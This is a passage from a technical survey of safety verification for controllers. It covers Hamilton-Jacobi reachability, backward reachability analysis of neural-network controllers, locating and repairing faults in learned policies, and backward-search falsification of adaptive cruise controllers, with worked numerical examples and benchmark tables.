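which is the gap that remains after full braking. At 20 m/s, V is 20 at a distance of 45 m, 0 at 25 m and −9 at 16 m. To test the formula against the equation, note that d falls at rate v and that v changes at rate u, which is −8 under full braking. The gradient of V is (1, −v/8), so ∇V · f = −v − uv/8. This is largest at u = −8, where it equals −v + v = 0. V does not change with time, and ℓ − V = v²/16 is never negative, so the smaller of the two terms is 0, as the equation requires.

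The calculation also produces a safe controller, because the action that maximises ∇V · f is the best one. The car doesn't have to take this action everywhere. It can keep driving while V is well above 0, as long as it brakes fully before V reaches 0.

If ice can reduce braking by up to 3 m/s², the worst case is the full reduction throughout the stop. The value function then becomes V = d − v²/10, and the edge of the unsafe region at 20 m/s moves from 25 to 40 m. The guarantee holds for any pattern of ice within this limit, but not for ice that reduces braking further.

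The same recursion can compute a backprojection set if the program uses the tested controller's action instead of maximising over u. For the late controller, the edge of this set is at 45 m.

### Grids and learned value functions

Programs normally solve the equation on a grid of states. Bansal and colleagues stress that this method handles nonlinear systems and regions of any shape. However, the memory and computing time it needs grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the braking car needs 10,000 points. A system with three variables needs a million, and one with six needs 10¹², or 8 terabytes at eight bytes per point. Making the six-dimensional grid twice as fine multiplies the number of points by 64. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes grid methods as practically intractable beyond about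 five dimensions.

*DeepReach* (2020) replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. The training program picks states and times at random, calculates how much the network's output violates the equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the violation, so it needs no precomputed values of V. Training starts at the final time, where V equals ℓ, and gradually adds earlier times.

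The choice of training points matters a great deal. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Park and Tu (2026) propose Steer2Reach, which runs the system forward from random states and trains on the states it visits. At each step, it uses the actions and disturbances that the current network scores as best for each player, with some added noise. They compared it with uniform random sampling and with MPC-DeepReach, which also trains on values that a planning algorithm estimates in simulation.

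For each method, they took a million starting states and compared the set that the network classified as safe with the set from which the network's own controller stayed safe in simulation. The table gives the overlap, which is the percentage of states in either set that were in both.

| Benchmark | State variables | Uniform sampling | MPC-DeepReach | Steer2Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2 | 83 | 97 | 97 |
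| Pursuit and evasion | 3 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Model racing car | 7 | 70 | 96 | 74 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 91 | 99 | 95 |
| Publisher and subscribers | 40 | 0 | 98 | 99 |

Steer2Reach solved the 40-dimensional problem in 51 minutes on one graphics processor. A grid with only ten values per variable would have 10⁴⁰ points. Steer2Reach probably did poorly on the racing car because small numerical errors in the car's simulated equations grow quickly at high speed, so the runs drift away from the real motion and the network trains on the wrong states.

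The overlap is an incomplete measure of safety. It penalises classifying a safe state as unsafe as much as classifying an unsafe state as safe, although only the second error is dangerous. In the benchmarks with a disturbance, the same network supplies both the controller and the disturbance. A stronger disturbance might cause failures from states that were counted as safe in the test.

A good fit to the equation doesn't rule out such errors. The true value function usually has kinks, for example where the best way around an obstacle switches from left to right. Random training points practically never fall on a kink, so a network can satisfy the equation at every training point and still be wrong. According to *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), such a network resolves the kinks in a way that overestimates safety.

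*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats a learned safe set as only a candidate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to derive a safety margin δ from the network's errors on a sample. Only states with an estimated value above δ count as safe. At a confidence level the user chooses, the probability that a state in this smaller set is unsafe is at most ε. If ε is 0.001, up to one state in a thousand may still be unsafe, and the method does not identify which. The guarantee therefore still allows the kind of rare failures that motivated searching backward instead of sampling.

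*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves a bound on the network's error. A solver searches the whole continuous domain for a point where the network violates the equation by more than a set tolerance. If it finds one, training continues. If no such point exists, the error bound holds everywhere and yields both an outer and an inner approximation of the unsafe region. The method requires a large amount of computation.

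### Why a network cannot run in reverse

Testing a particular neural controller requires its backprojection set. A program could also compute this on a grid, but the computation would again grow exponentially with the number of variables. Methods that describe sets by simple shapes, such as boxes, generally scale better, but they naturally work forward. They take a box of states, pass it through the network and the equations of motion, and return a box that contains every possible next state.

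To go backward in the same way, a program would have to recover the network's inputs from its outputs. Rober and colleagues name two obstacles. First, the activation function may not be reversible. ReLU, a common one, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could come from 0 or any negative number. Second, the weight matrices often have no inverse. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and its output is 3, the inputs could be 5 and 2, or 1,005 and 1,002. If its output is 0, we learn only that x₁ is no larger than x₂. Tracing a small set of actions back through such neurons can produce an infinitely large set of states.

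Some researchers design networks that are invertible, but this would restrict the analysis to controllers built for the purpose.

### Bounding the backprojection set

The first results were for inner approximations. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) gave a formula for states that are sure to reach a target in one step under the network. This is useful for a goal, but an analyst who wants to avoid the target needs a set that leaves out no state that could reach it. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, found a way to compute such an outer approximation for systems with linear equations of motion, and they needed only forward tools to do it:

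1. Ignore the network and consider only the control limits, such as the maximum acceleration. For each state variable, find the smallest and largest values from which some permitted action leads into the target. The result is a box that contains the backward reachable set.
2. Relax the network over this box. A standard tool calculates two linear functions, one below the network's output and one above it, for every state in the box.
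3. For each state variable, find the smallest and largest values in the box from which some action between the two linear functions leads into the target. The result is a smaller box that contains the backprojection set.

The network's output always lies between the two linear functions, so any state from which the network steers into the target meets the conditions in step 3 and lies inside the final box. Each minimum or maximum is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. In the longer version of the work, Rober and colleagues extended the method to nonlinear systems by bounding the equations of motion with piecewise-linear functions. They could then represent a ReLU network exactly, with an on-off variable for each neuron, but the resulting mixed-integer programs take much longer to solve.

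As a numerical example of these steps, a hypothetical robot is d metres from a wall. It can move up to 10 m towards the wall in one step and must not come within 1 m of it. Its network is a single neuron that outputs the distance to move, max(0, d − 4), so the robot drives to 4 m from the wall and stays there. The true backprojection set contains only distances up to 1 m, where the robot has already failed.

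In step 1, the robot could get within 1 m of the wall from at most 11 m away, so the box runs from 0 to 11. In step 2, the upper linear function over this box is 7d/11, which equals the neuron's output at both ends (0 at d = 0 and 7 at d = 11) and exceeds it in between. In step 3, a robot that moves 7d/11 ends up 4d/11 from the wall, which is at most 1 m if d ≤ 2.75. The computed set therefore runs from 0 to 2.75 m, which includes the true set and 1.75 m of false alarm.

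### How the errors grow and shrink

The false alarm grows as the search goes back further. If the next round takes 2.75 m as its target, the same calculation gives 8.8 m, while the true limit is still 1 m. The analysis can no longer show that a robot starting 5 m from the wall is safe, although it never gets closer than 4 m.

Rober and colleagues call a search "concrete" if it uses each box as the next target. In a "symbolic" search, the program puts several steps into one problem, so the path has to end in the original failure states and not just in the previous box. This gives tighter sets but larger problems to solve. They also tried a mixture, with a symbolic step after every few concrete ones.

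Rober and colleagues measured the effect on a simple vehicle with two state variables, position and speed, controlled by a network with two layers of five neurons. At the last step of the concrete search, the computed box had about 23 times the area of the tightest box around the true set. Refining the boxes by requiring every path to pass through the later ones reduced this factor to 3.7 and increased the calculation time from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds.

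Partitioning reduces the error from relaxing the network, because a straight line fits the network's output better over a smaller region. If we split the robot's box at 5.5 m, the neuron is exactly linear in the upper half, and the robot always ends at 4 m, so no state there leads to failure. In the lower half, the limit falls from 2.75 to 1.375 m. Splitting the lower half once more gives the exact limit of 1 m.

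With several state variables, splitting into equal pieces soon produces too many of them. Rober and colleagues tested their method on a quadrotor with six variables. Proving that it would avoid an obstacle took five pieces per variable, or 15,625 in total, and 3,796 seconds. Two improvements to how the program handles its linear programs reduced the time to 1,365 seconds, and a guided choice of pieces reduced it to 28. The guided method first simulates random states and draws a box around those that reach the target. It then repeatedly splits the piece that extends farthest from the box. It doesn't split anything inside the box, because the final result has to contain the box anyway, or any piece from which the target can't be reached.

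The quadrotor analysis needed only one backward step. The computed backprojection set lay entirely within the failure set, so further steps could not add any states. This is the fixpoint from the finite case, and it makes the proof valid for any number of steps. Without a fixpoint, the proof covers only the steps the program has computed.

Some error remains however finely the program splits the region, because it encloses each result in a box with sides parallel to the axes. The box around a long diagonal set is much larger than the set.

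### Two robots and a hidden fault

In a second experiment, a robot has to drive around an obstacle. If it starts above the centre line, its network steers it over the top, and otherwise underneath. Rober and colleagues chose a starting region that straddles the line. A forward analysis that encloses all future positions in a single box has to cover both routes and everything between them, including the obstacle, so it can't prove the robot safe. Splitting the starting region would help only if the split fell exactly where the network switches between the routes. The backward sets stayed close to the obstacle and never touched the starting region, which proved safety over nine steps. The backward analysis took 2 seconds and the forward analysis half a second.

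This scenario suits backward search particularly well because the network steers away from the obstacle. Few states lead to the obstacle, so the sets stay small.

The nonlinear version of the robot also passed, but its backward sets unexpectedly moved off to the right, away from both the obstacle and the starting region, which meant that the robot could drive into the obstacle from that side. Simulations from the first of these sets confirmed this. The problem arose because the network represented the robot's heading as an angle between 0 and 2π. The correct heading was close to 0 just above the centre line and close to 2π just below it, both of which point right. But the network's output changes continuously, so somewhere between the two it must pass through π, which sends the robot left into the obstacle.

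The analysis had proved that no run from the starting region reaches the obstacle, so no such run would have revealed this fault. Rober and colleagues point out that if the angles had been between −π and π instead, the fault would have appeared on the left, the backward sets would have reached the starting region, and the system would have been unsafe.

### What inner and outer approximations prove

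An outer approximation of the backprojection set contains every state from which the controller can reach failure. If no starting state lies in it, the system is safe for the steps that the search covers. An inner approximation contains only states that lead to failure, so if any starting state lies in it, the system is unsafe.

| Position of the starting states | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| All outside the outer approximation | Safe for the steps covered |
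| At least one inside the inner approximation | Unsafe |
| At least one inside the outer approximation, none inside the inner | Inconclusive |

Suppose an analyst of the late-braking car doesn't know the true limit of 45 m and computes an outer approximation of 50 m and an inner one of 40 m. A car that starts at 60 m is then provably safe, and one that starts at 30 m provably collides. The analysis is inconclusive between 40 m and 50 m, even though the car would stop in time from 47 m and collide from 43 m. The analyst can try to narrow this gap with more partitioning or symbolic steps, or simulate runs that start inside it. A single collision shows that the gap contains unsafe states, but a safe run shows only that its own starting state is safe, and only if the outcome isn't random.

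Rober and colleagues also trained a network with a deliberate fault that steered the robot towards the obstacle from some states. The outer sets then overlapped the starting region, so the program correctly did not certify the controller. The overlap alone did not prove that a collision was possible. A simulation proved it, with the robot reaching the obstacle after six seconds.

For nonlinear systems, Akinwande and colleagues compute outer approximations of the "may" predecessors of states to avoid, and inner approximations of the "must" predecessors of goals. Swapping the two would invalidate the proofs, because an inner set could omit a route to failure and an outer set could include a state that misses the goal. They don't apply inner sets to failure states, but the definition allows it. Every state in such a set would fail whatever the disturbance.

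Their method for outer sets, DRiPy, builds on an idea from *DRIP* (2022), which uses each result as the region for the next calculation. The made-up robot shows why this works. The first calculation relaxed the neuron over 0 to 11 m and gave a limit of 2.75 m. Between 0 and 2.75 m the neuron's output is always 0, so relaxing it again over this smaller region gives the exact limit of 1 m. DRiPy extends the idea to nonlinear systems and repeats the calculation until the volume hardly shrinks or ten rounds have passed. It doesn't need control limits because it can start from the system's whole operating region.

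Inner sets can be computed using only forward steps through the network. The program looks for the largest box of states whose forward image, even when overestimated, lies entirely inside the target. Akinwande and colleagues tried three ways of finding candidate boxes. SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre until it passes the forward check. CRISP samples states, keeps those that pass, and fits a large box inside the region they span. CLEAN looks for a large box that contains none of the samples that failed. CRISP did best on most of the benchmarks.

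### Combining forward and backward analysis in FABRIC

FABRIC, the strategy that Akinwande and colleagues build from these parts, divides the time to be checked between forward and backward search. To show that a system avoids failure for 20 steps, for example, it computes outer approximations of the states that the system can reach in its first 15 steps and of the states that can reach failure within 5. The system is safe for those 20 steps if none of the forward sets overlaps the failure states and the last forward set doesn't overlap any of the backward sets. To show that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC checks that the last forward set lies entirely inside an inner approximation of the states that are certain to reach the goal.

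The method was tested on three systems from a verification competition: a cart that must stay within a safe region, a simplified car, and a simplified aircraft whose orientation the network controls. Each system had controllers of three sizes, trained to imitate a planning algorithm.

DRiPy produced much smaller outer sets than the nonlinear method of Rober and colleagues. After five steps back, with the smallest network in each case, the volume was

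- 3.5 times smaller for the cart, but the calculation took 5.2 seconds instead of 1.1;
- 46 times smaller for the car, in 1,898 seconds instead of 5,501;
- nearly 3,000 times smaller for the aircraft, in 1,166 seconds instead of 1,872.

These factors partly reflect a 900-second time limit on each solver call. The older method often exceeded this limit on the car and the aircraft, which left it with looser bounds.

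Inner sets were harder to compute. BURNS, the only earlier tool for such systems, found a larger set than CRISP for the cart but no usable set for the car or the aircraft. CRISP found certified sets for all three, although the aircraft's set took about an hour and a half to compute.

The next table compares FABRIC with a leading method that only searches forward. The times are in seconds, and the ranges cover the three network sizes.

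| System | State variables | Steps forward + backward | Forward only | FABRIC, avoiding failure | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 15 + 5 | 2.0–3.3 | 6.4–8.9 | 10–17 |
| Car | 4 | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 | 260–409 | 261–385 |
| Aircraft | 6 | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 | 3,459–4,182 | 7,350–10,659 |

On the cart, the backward part takes more time than it saves. On the car, replacing the last three of 50 forward steps makes the safety check four to seven times faster. On the aircraft, the safety check is only about 1.7 times faster, and the goal check is slower.

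One forward run answers both questions, whereas FABRIC needs a separate backward analysis for each. FABRIC still gets both answers two to three times faster on the car, according to Akinwande and colleagues, but may take twice as long on the aircraft. For an analyst concerned only with failure, the column for avoiding it is the fair comparison. The best division between forward and backward steps is unknown. Akinwande and colleagues always made at least three quarters of the steps forward, because a backward step usually takes more computation, and left optimising the split for future work.

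The largest system in these tests has six state variables. Park and Tu's main comparison goes up to 40, and they also ran Steer2Reach on versions of the publisher-subscriber problem with up to 500. But Park and Tu estimate, without proof, what the best controller could achieve, while Akinwande and colleagues prove what one particular controller will do over a fixed number of steps.

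## Finding the decision that led from safety to failure

A failing run shows that a policy can fail, but not whether a better policy could have avoided the failure or at which step failure became unavoidable. Suppose a rollout of the seven-state example goes S, A, B, C, F. The log lists the states and actions in order but doesn't mark any step as the mistake.

The agent made its mistake in B, where it could have gone left. One step later, in C, the last state before the failure, it had no choice. To recognise the mistake, a tester has to know what would have happened if the agent had gone left, and the log doesn't record that.

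### Avoidable failures and faults

Much of the early work on policy testing searched for sequences of outcomes under which the policy fails. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, objected that an unavoidable failure is not a fault in the policy. They call a state a bug only if some other policy would do better from there. Their experiments used tasks without randomness, in which the aim was either to reach a goal or to reach it at the lowest cost.

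Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, applied the idea to safety. They set V^π(s) to 1 if the policy π can reach a failure state from s, and to 0 otherwise. V*(s) is the lowest value that any policy achieves from s. The states where V^π is 1 form the backprojection set, and those where V* is 1 form the unsafe region. A bug is a state in the first set but not in the second. For the policy that goes right in B, the values are:

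| State | V^π | V* | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, B | 1 | 0 | bug |
| C, U | 1 | 1 | failure not avoidable with certainty |
| F | 1 | 1 | failure |
| G | 0 | 0 | safe |

S and A are bugs even though the agent has no choice in either. Jain and colleagues describe a car that accelerates towards a wall. Every earlier state in that run is also a bug, including the one 27 steps before, when the car turned a corner. An engineer therefore can't tell from a list of bugs which decision to change, and Steinmetz and colleagues left that problem open.

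Jain and colleagues define a safety fault as a state s and the policy's action π(s), where s is safe but the action can lead into the unsafe region. In symbols, V*(s) = 0, and V*(s′) = 1 for at least one possible next state s′. The only fault in the example is taking "right" in state B.

Steinmetz and colleagues had considered a similar local definition and rejected it. In their counterexample, an agent in either of two states can go directly to the goal or cross to the other state. Crossing can be part of a good policy, as long as the agent then goes to the goal. A policy that crosses in both states never reaches the goal, although neither decision is wrong by itself.

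This objection does not apply to safety. If a policy starts in a safe state and commits no fault, every possible next state is safe, and so is every state after that. The agent may go back and forth forever, but it never fails. Any failing run from a safe state therefore contains at least one fault, because the run has to enter the unsafe region somewhere.

### Boundary states in Super Mario

An earlier method, from *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022), uses only a simulator to find boundary states, where one action led to the goal and another led only to failure. It runs a depth-first search, which follows one sequence of actions as far as it can. When the search reaches a failure, it backtracks to the previous state and tries another action, and if every action there fails, it backtracks further. The search ends with the first run that reaches the goal.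 The boundary states are the states on this run that the search had to backtrack to.

If outcomes are random, trying an action once may miss one of them, so the search repeats each action. An outcome with probability 0.1 needs 22 repetitions to have a 90% chance of appearing at least once, by the same formula as for rollouts.

Tappler and colleagues tested agents trained on the video game Super Mario Bros. In each test, they replayed the actions that lead to a boundary state and then let the agent play the next 40 steps. The agent with the largest set of actions failed about 38% of these tests, while an agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10%. Starting some tests slightly before or after the boundary states revealed more failures. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training the agents had taken days on a cluster.

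They avoided starting an agent in a state that was already lost, because such a test would show nothing about the agent's decisions. But they count a state as lost only if failure follows with probability 1 under every policy. Half the runs from C end well, so C is not lost by this definition. That makes C the boundary state instead of B, and a test that starts in C fails half the time whatever the policy does.

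The method also depends on a single successful run. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) criticizes this dependence because such a run may be hard to find and may not lead to every dangerous situation.

### From a failing run to a fault

Jain and colleagues start from the tested policy's own failures. Their procedure needs a model of the transitions and has three steps.

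The first is fuzzing, which means automatically generating large numbers of test cases, usually with a bias towards cases more likely to expose failures. The policy still chooses the actions, but the tester chooses the outcomes. The model lists the possible outcomes without their probabilities, and this alone can make rare failures easier to find. In the seven-state example, a tester who picks each outcome with equal probability reaches F in three runs out of eight, instead of one in 182.

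In larger systems, Jain and colleagues also estimate how far each possible next state is from failure and steer the run towards the one closest to failure. For example, if a truck fails by driving past position 10, it is three units from failure at position 7. When several next states are equally close, the program can look further ahead along the policy until one of them is closest.

The second step is to decide which states along the failing run are safe. Jain and colleagues used TarjanSafe and several general planning algorithms for this, and the iPI algorithm of Schmalz and Jain could also be used. One safe policy proves that a state is safe, but proving that a state is unsafe is usually harder because the search has to rule out every policy.

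The third step is to identify the faults. The program works backward from the end of the run and stores its results so each check can use earlier ones. On the run S, A, B, C, F, it first finds that C is unsafe. It then finds that B is safe because of "left", which makes "right" in B a fault. A and S are also safe, and their actions cannot lead into the unsafe region, so the run contains no other fault.

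The program has to check the whole run because a lucky outcome can take the agent back out of the unsafe region. For example, if the lucky outcome in C led to B instead of G, the policy could go right several times before it failed. If outcomes are not random, every action in an unsafe state leads to another unsafe state, so a failing run from a safe state contains exactly one fault.

Jain and colleagues also asked whether a small change to the policy would be enough to avoid failure. They call a state r-safe if some safe policy differs from the tested one at most r times along any run. B is 1-safe, since the agent needs to go left only once. But on the test tasks, searching for policies with one or two changes missed many bugs and didn't confirm bugs any faster. Safe policies often keep the agent in a cycle, and if the changed decision is part of the cycle, the agent repeats it on every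 lap, and each repeat counts as another change.

### How often the procedure finds a fault

The experiments covered 13 tasks, including stacking blocks, solving sliding-tile puzzles, following a car and balancing a pole. In the truck tasks, which were new, a truck drives along a line and must not run past either end. It can change its speed by only one unit at a time, and in some versions accelerating or braking may fail.

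The policies were neural networks. For most tasks, Jain and colleagues used networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units and trained them by Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action. For each task, they chose the best-performing network among those that were unsafe.

Each fuzzing method ran 1,000 times per task. Steering towards failure found many more failing runs than choosing outcomes uniformly, especially with unlimited lookahead, which was also by far the slowest method. No method found a failing run in the block-stacking tasks. In the four control tasks, which have no random outcomes, all the methods behaved identically.

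With limits of 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory, TarjanSafe almost always took only a fraction of a second to decide whether a state was safe. Value iteration almost always ran out of memory before it finished building the set of states. Another planning algorithm, LRTDP, did slightly better than TarjanSafe on the hardest unsafe states but was slower overall.

TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. The other 14% must have either started in the unsafe region or exceeded the limits, since all other failing runs contain a fault. Jain and colleagues do not separate these two cases.

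The experiment used policies chosen for being unsafe and runs steered towards failure, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often trained policies contain faults. It still suggests that an engineer can usually trace a failure in such tasks to one decision with little effort. Jain and colleagues left repairing the policies to future work. They mention further training and shields, which override an agent's dangerous actions while it is running.

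### How assumptions move the fault

Whether a decision is a fault depends on the model, the permitted actions and the definition of failure. Suppose the late-braking car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 44 m from the obstacle when its one-second delay begins. It is 24 m away when it starts to brake but needs 25 m to stop, so it collides. The next table shows when the car can no longer be guaranteed to avoid failure.

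| Assumption | Distance at the last chance | Time since the delay began |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes provide 8 m/s² | 25 m | 0.95 s |
| Controller may use at most 6.25 m/s² | 32 m | 0.60 s |
| Coming within 10 m of the obstacle counts as failure | 35 m | 0.45 s |
| Ice may reduce braking by 3 m/s² | 40 m | 0.20 s |

The car does the same thing in all four cases, and its log would be identical. If the car could also swerve, it might still be able to avoid the collision when the delay ends, and the fault would come later.

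The definition also ignores how likely an outcome is. An action that leads into the unsafe region once in a million attempts is as much a fault as one that always does. If every action in every state has some tiny chance of causing failure, then every state is unsafe. The analysis then finds no faults, however reckless the policy, because a fault has to begin in a safe state. The definition also assumes that the agent sees the full state, so a driver's failure to brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry could count as a fault.

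Even when the assumptions are right, the fault isn't always the best decision to change. It marks the last moment when the agent could still be certain of avoiding failure, and by then the car needs an emergency stop. Braking gently from further away would also prevent the collision. An engineer who wants a comfortable ride should change what the controller does in earlier states, which are bugs but not faults.

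### Repair by stepping back

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, go back only as far as they need to. Their method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and take the same action throughout each cell. It works as follows:

1. Compute boxes that contain all states the system can reach, one step at a time, until some box can lead to failure or into a region already known to be lost.
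2. Look for a different action that is safe from this box.
3. If there is none, go back to the box one step earlier and look for actions that keep the system safe for two steps. Continue in this way, adding one step each time, until the search succeeds or passes the start.
4. Change the controller's action in the affected cells and repeat the forward check from the first step that the change could affect.

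In the seven-state example, the forward check would stop at C, because F can follow. C has no other action, so the search would go back to B and replace "right" with "left". The search never reaches U, because it goes back only through boxes the forward check has already visited.

Different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A solver then looks for one set of actions that prevents all the failures and stays close to the original controller. If it finds none, the program goes back further for some of the conflicting repairs. When it can't go back any further, it returns "unknown". A safe controller may still exist, since the boxes are outer approximations and the program may not have tried every action.

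The first test used a cruise control that must not hit a slower car in front. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for an unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. With starting distances of up to 30 m, remembering lost regions cut the time for repair and verification from 163 seconds to 29. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact unsafe region from the start, repair and verification took 3 seconds.

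The process took 19 seconds and changed about 13% of the cells when starting distances went up to 100 m and full braking was the only alternative action. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues retrained the original controllers for 200,000 steps with a method that, like this version of ReachECO, was given only the set of failure states. None of the retrained controllers was safe in every simulation, and some earned much lower rewards than before.

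The second test was a docking manoeuvre that required more than 850 steps of analysis. ReachECO took between 15 minutes and just over an hour to certify each of the three controllers. One needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells. The third, which had failed in about a quarter of its simulated runs, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of its total.

In the third test, a car had to steer between two obstacles. The original controller never failed in 1,000 simulations, but the forward check found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. The simulations had almost never visited some of these cells. The changes there may have removed rare failures or only false alarms caused by the outer approximations. So a cell that ReachECO changes doesn't necessarily contain a fault in Jain and colleagues'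 sense.

All three systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider larger ones the most important challenge for future work.

### Retraining from earlier states

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) retrain the policy instead of changing individual actions. Their policies are decision trees, which choose an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. One tree they checked, trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, had a nearly perfect average score. It failed within 200 steps from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need about 25 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure.

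VESPA computes the reachable states forward until some violate the safety requirement. It records the actions that led there, so it can go back by reversing the equations of motion for each action in turn, without inverting the policy. It goes back a preset number of steps to a region of earlier states. Half of the new training episodes start in such regions and the rest in ordinary starting states. VESPA then checks the retrained policy and repeats the process if necessary.

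Going back gives the policy time to learn a different response, because training from the violation itself would be too late. But VESPA doesn't check whether the earlier region is safe, so the number of steps has to be guessed or tuned. Every policy may still fail if training starts too few steps back, while going back too many starts it far from the decision that matters. For the pole, König and colleagues tried 2, 6, 10 and 14 steps and chose 10.

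They compared VESPA with an otherwise identical process in which all training episodes began in ordinary starting states. On the pole task, the original policies were provably safe for 63.8 steps on average. VESPA increased this to at least 92.7 and the comparison process to at least 85.2. VESPA took two rounds of retraining to match the comparison process's result after ten. Neither produced a policy that was provably safe for all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 VESPA runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score also fell, from 496 to 423 with VESPA and to 477 with the comparison process.

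The second task was to drive an underpowered car out of a valley within 200 steps, and taking longer counted as failure. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA produced a policy that provably succeeds from every starting state, compared with 46 of 60 for the comparison process. On this task VESPA went back all 200 steps, to the car's starting state, because the outcome depends heavily on the first few actions. The extra successes therefore came from practising difficult starts, and VESPA did not try to locate the decision that made the car late.

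## Generating test scenarios backward from a collision

A tester who can run a controller in a simulator often cannot compute whole sets of states, because the controller is a black box or the system has too many variables. Backward search can still help the tester choose where to start each simulation. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tried this on driving software in three ways. They built a tree of earlier states from situations where a crash could no longer be ruled out, started tests at the edge of the region from which a car can still stay safe, and trained an adversary to reproduce a known failure from earlier and earlier moments. Most of the tools published in 2026 search forward instead.

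All of this work is falsification, the search for a counterexample (a run that breaks a safety requirement). Klischat (2023), in *Generating Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Motion Planning Algorithms of Autonomous Vehicles*, contrasts falsification with testing against a fixed catalogue of scenarios. A falsification tool adapts its scenarios to the controller, so it usually finds failures in fewer simulations. But each controller then faces different scenarios, so the results are poorly suited to comparing controllers or estimating a controller's overall performance.

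### Growing a tree from unsafe states

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down when it gets too close to the car in front. In *Computationally Efficient Safety Falsification of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues (2019) looked for movements of the car in front that make the car behind run into it.

A random search is unlikely to reach a collision, so they searched for a larger set of states, those in which the following car will collide if the leader brakes as hard as it can, even if the follower immediately does the same. This is the unsafe region from the braking car example, with a moving obstacle. Suppose both cars can brake at 8 m/s² and their brakes act immediately. A follower at 30 m/s needs 56.25 m to stop and a leader at 20 m/s needs 25 m, so any gap up to 31.25 m is unsafe.

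The forward search builds a rapidly-exploring random tree, a structure that spreads quickly through a large space of possibilities. Each node holds the state of both cars. At every step of 0.1 s, the program draws a random gap and speed difference, finds the node closest to them, and chooses the acceleration of the lead car that brings the actual gap and speed difference as close as possible to the drawn values. The real controller drives the following car. The program creates 250 nodes per step. As soon as one of them is unsafe, the lead car brakes fully and the collision follows.

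The backward search starts with 250 random unsafe states. Finding earlier states for the leader is easy, because the tester decides how it moves and the equations of motion also work in reverse. The following car is harder, since nobody can run its controller backward. Koschi and colleagues solved this by guessing and checking:

1. Give the following car a random acceleration and calculate where it would have been one step earlier.
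2. Use the tree to choose an earlier state for the leader.
3. Run the real controller forward from this earlier state while the leader repeats the movements stored in the tree.
4. Keep the earlier state if it is itself unsafe or if the forward run reaches an unsafe state. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from the states that remain until one of them is safe.

The counterexample is the forward run from that safe state, continued with full braking by the leader until the cars collide.

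For example, the program might start from an unsafe state with a gap of 31 m and the same speeds as before. It assumes that the follower was accelerating at 1 m/s² and the leader was braking at 8 m/s². One step earlier, the follower's speed was therefore 29.9 m/s, the leader's was 20.8 m/s, and the gap was 31.96 m. That earlier state is safe, because at those speeds only gaps up to 28.84 m are unsafe. If the real controller also accelerates at 1 m/s² there, the car enters the unsafe region and the program has found a counterexample. If the controller brakes at 5 m/s² instead, the gap after one step is 31.03 m and only gaps up to 29.02 m are unsafe, so the program discards the earlier state.

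Every state that passes the check belongs to the controller's backprojection set, as far as the simulator is accurate. The tree contains only these states, so it has no false alarms like those in the boxes computed for neural-network controllers, but it proves nothing about the states it leaves out.

### Results for four cruise controllers

Koschi and colleagues tested four controllers, assuming no reaction delay. The simplest was a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which corrects errors in distance and speed. The second used the intelligent driver model (IDM), a standard car-following formula. The third had a collision-avoidance function that reacts more strongly to speed differences as the gap shrinks. The fourth had a formal safety guarantee, which relied on switching to a prepared emergency braking profile if its planner could not keep a safe distance.

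They compared the methods on the first three controllers, with 100 runs each and at most 600 steps per run. The standard forward search does not use unsafe states, so it has to reach a collision by itself. Each cell gives the number of runs that found a collision, followed by the average computing time per run.

| Controller | Standard forward search | Forward search using unsafe states | Backward search | Random simulation |
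|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 0; 84.8 s | 94; 10.8 s | 100; 0.30 s | 1; 17.8 s |
| IDM | 0; 82.9 s | 13; 73.8 s | 100; 0.45 s | 11; 16.3 s |
| Collision avoidance | 0; 84.7 s | 0; 81.6 s | 100; 0.29 s | 0; 8.8 s |

The larger target explains much of the improvement on the PI controller. The standard search entered the unsafe region 4,306 times without making use of it. On the IDM controller, random simulation found almost as many collisions as the improved forward search in less than a quarter of the time.

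Koschi and colleagues describe the backward search as 300 times faster than standard approaches. For the collision-avoidance controller, this ratio compares successful backward runs with forward runs that reached the step limit without finding anything, so the real difference could be larger.

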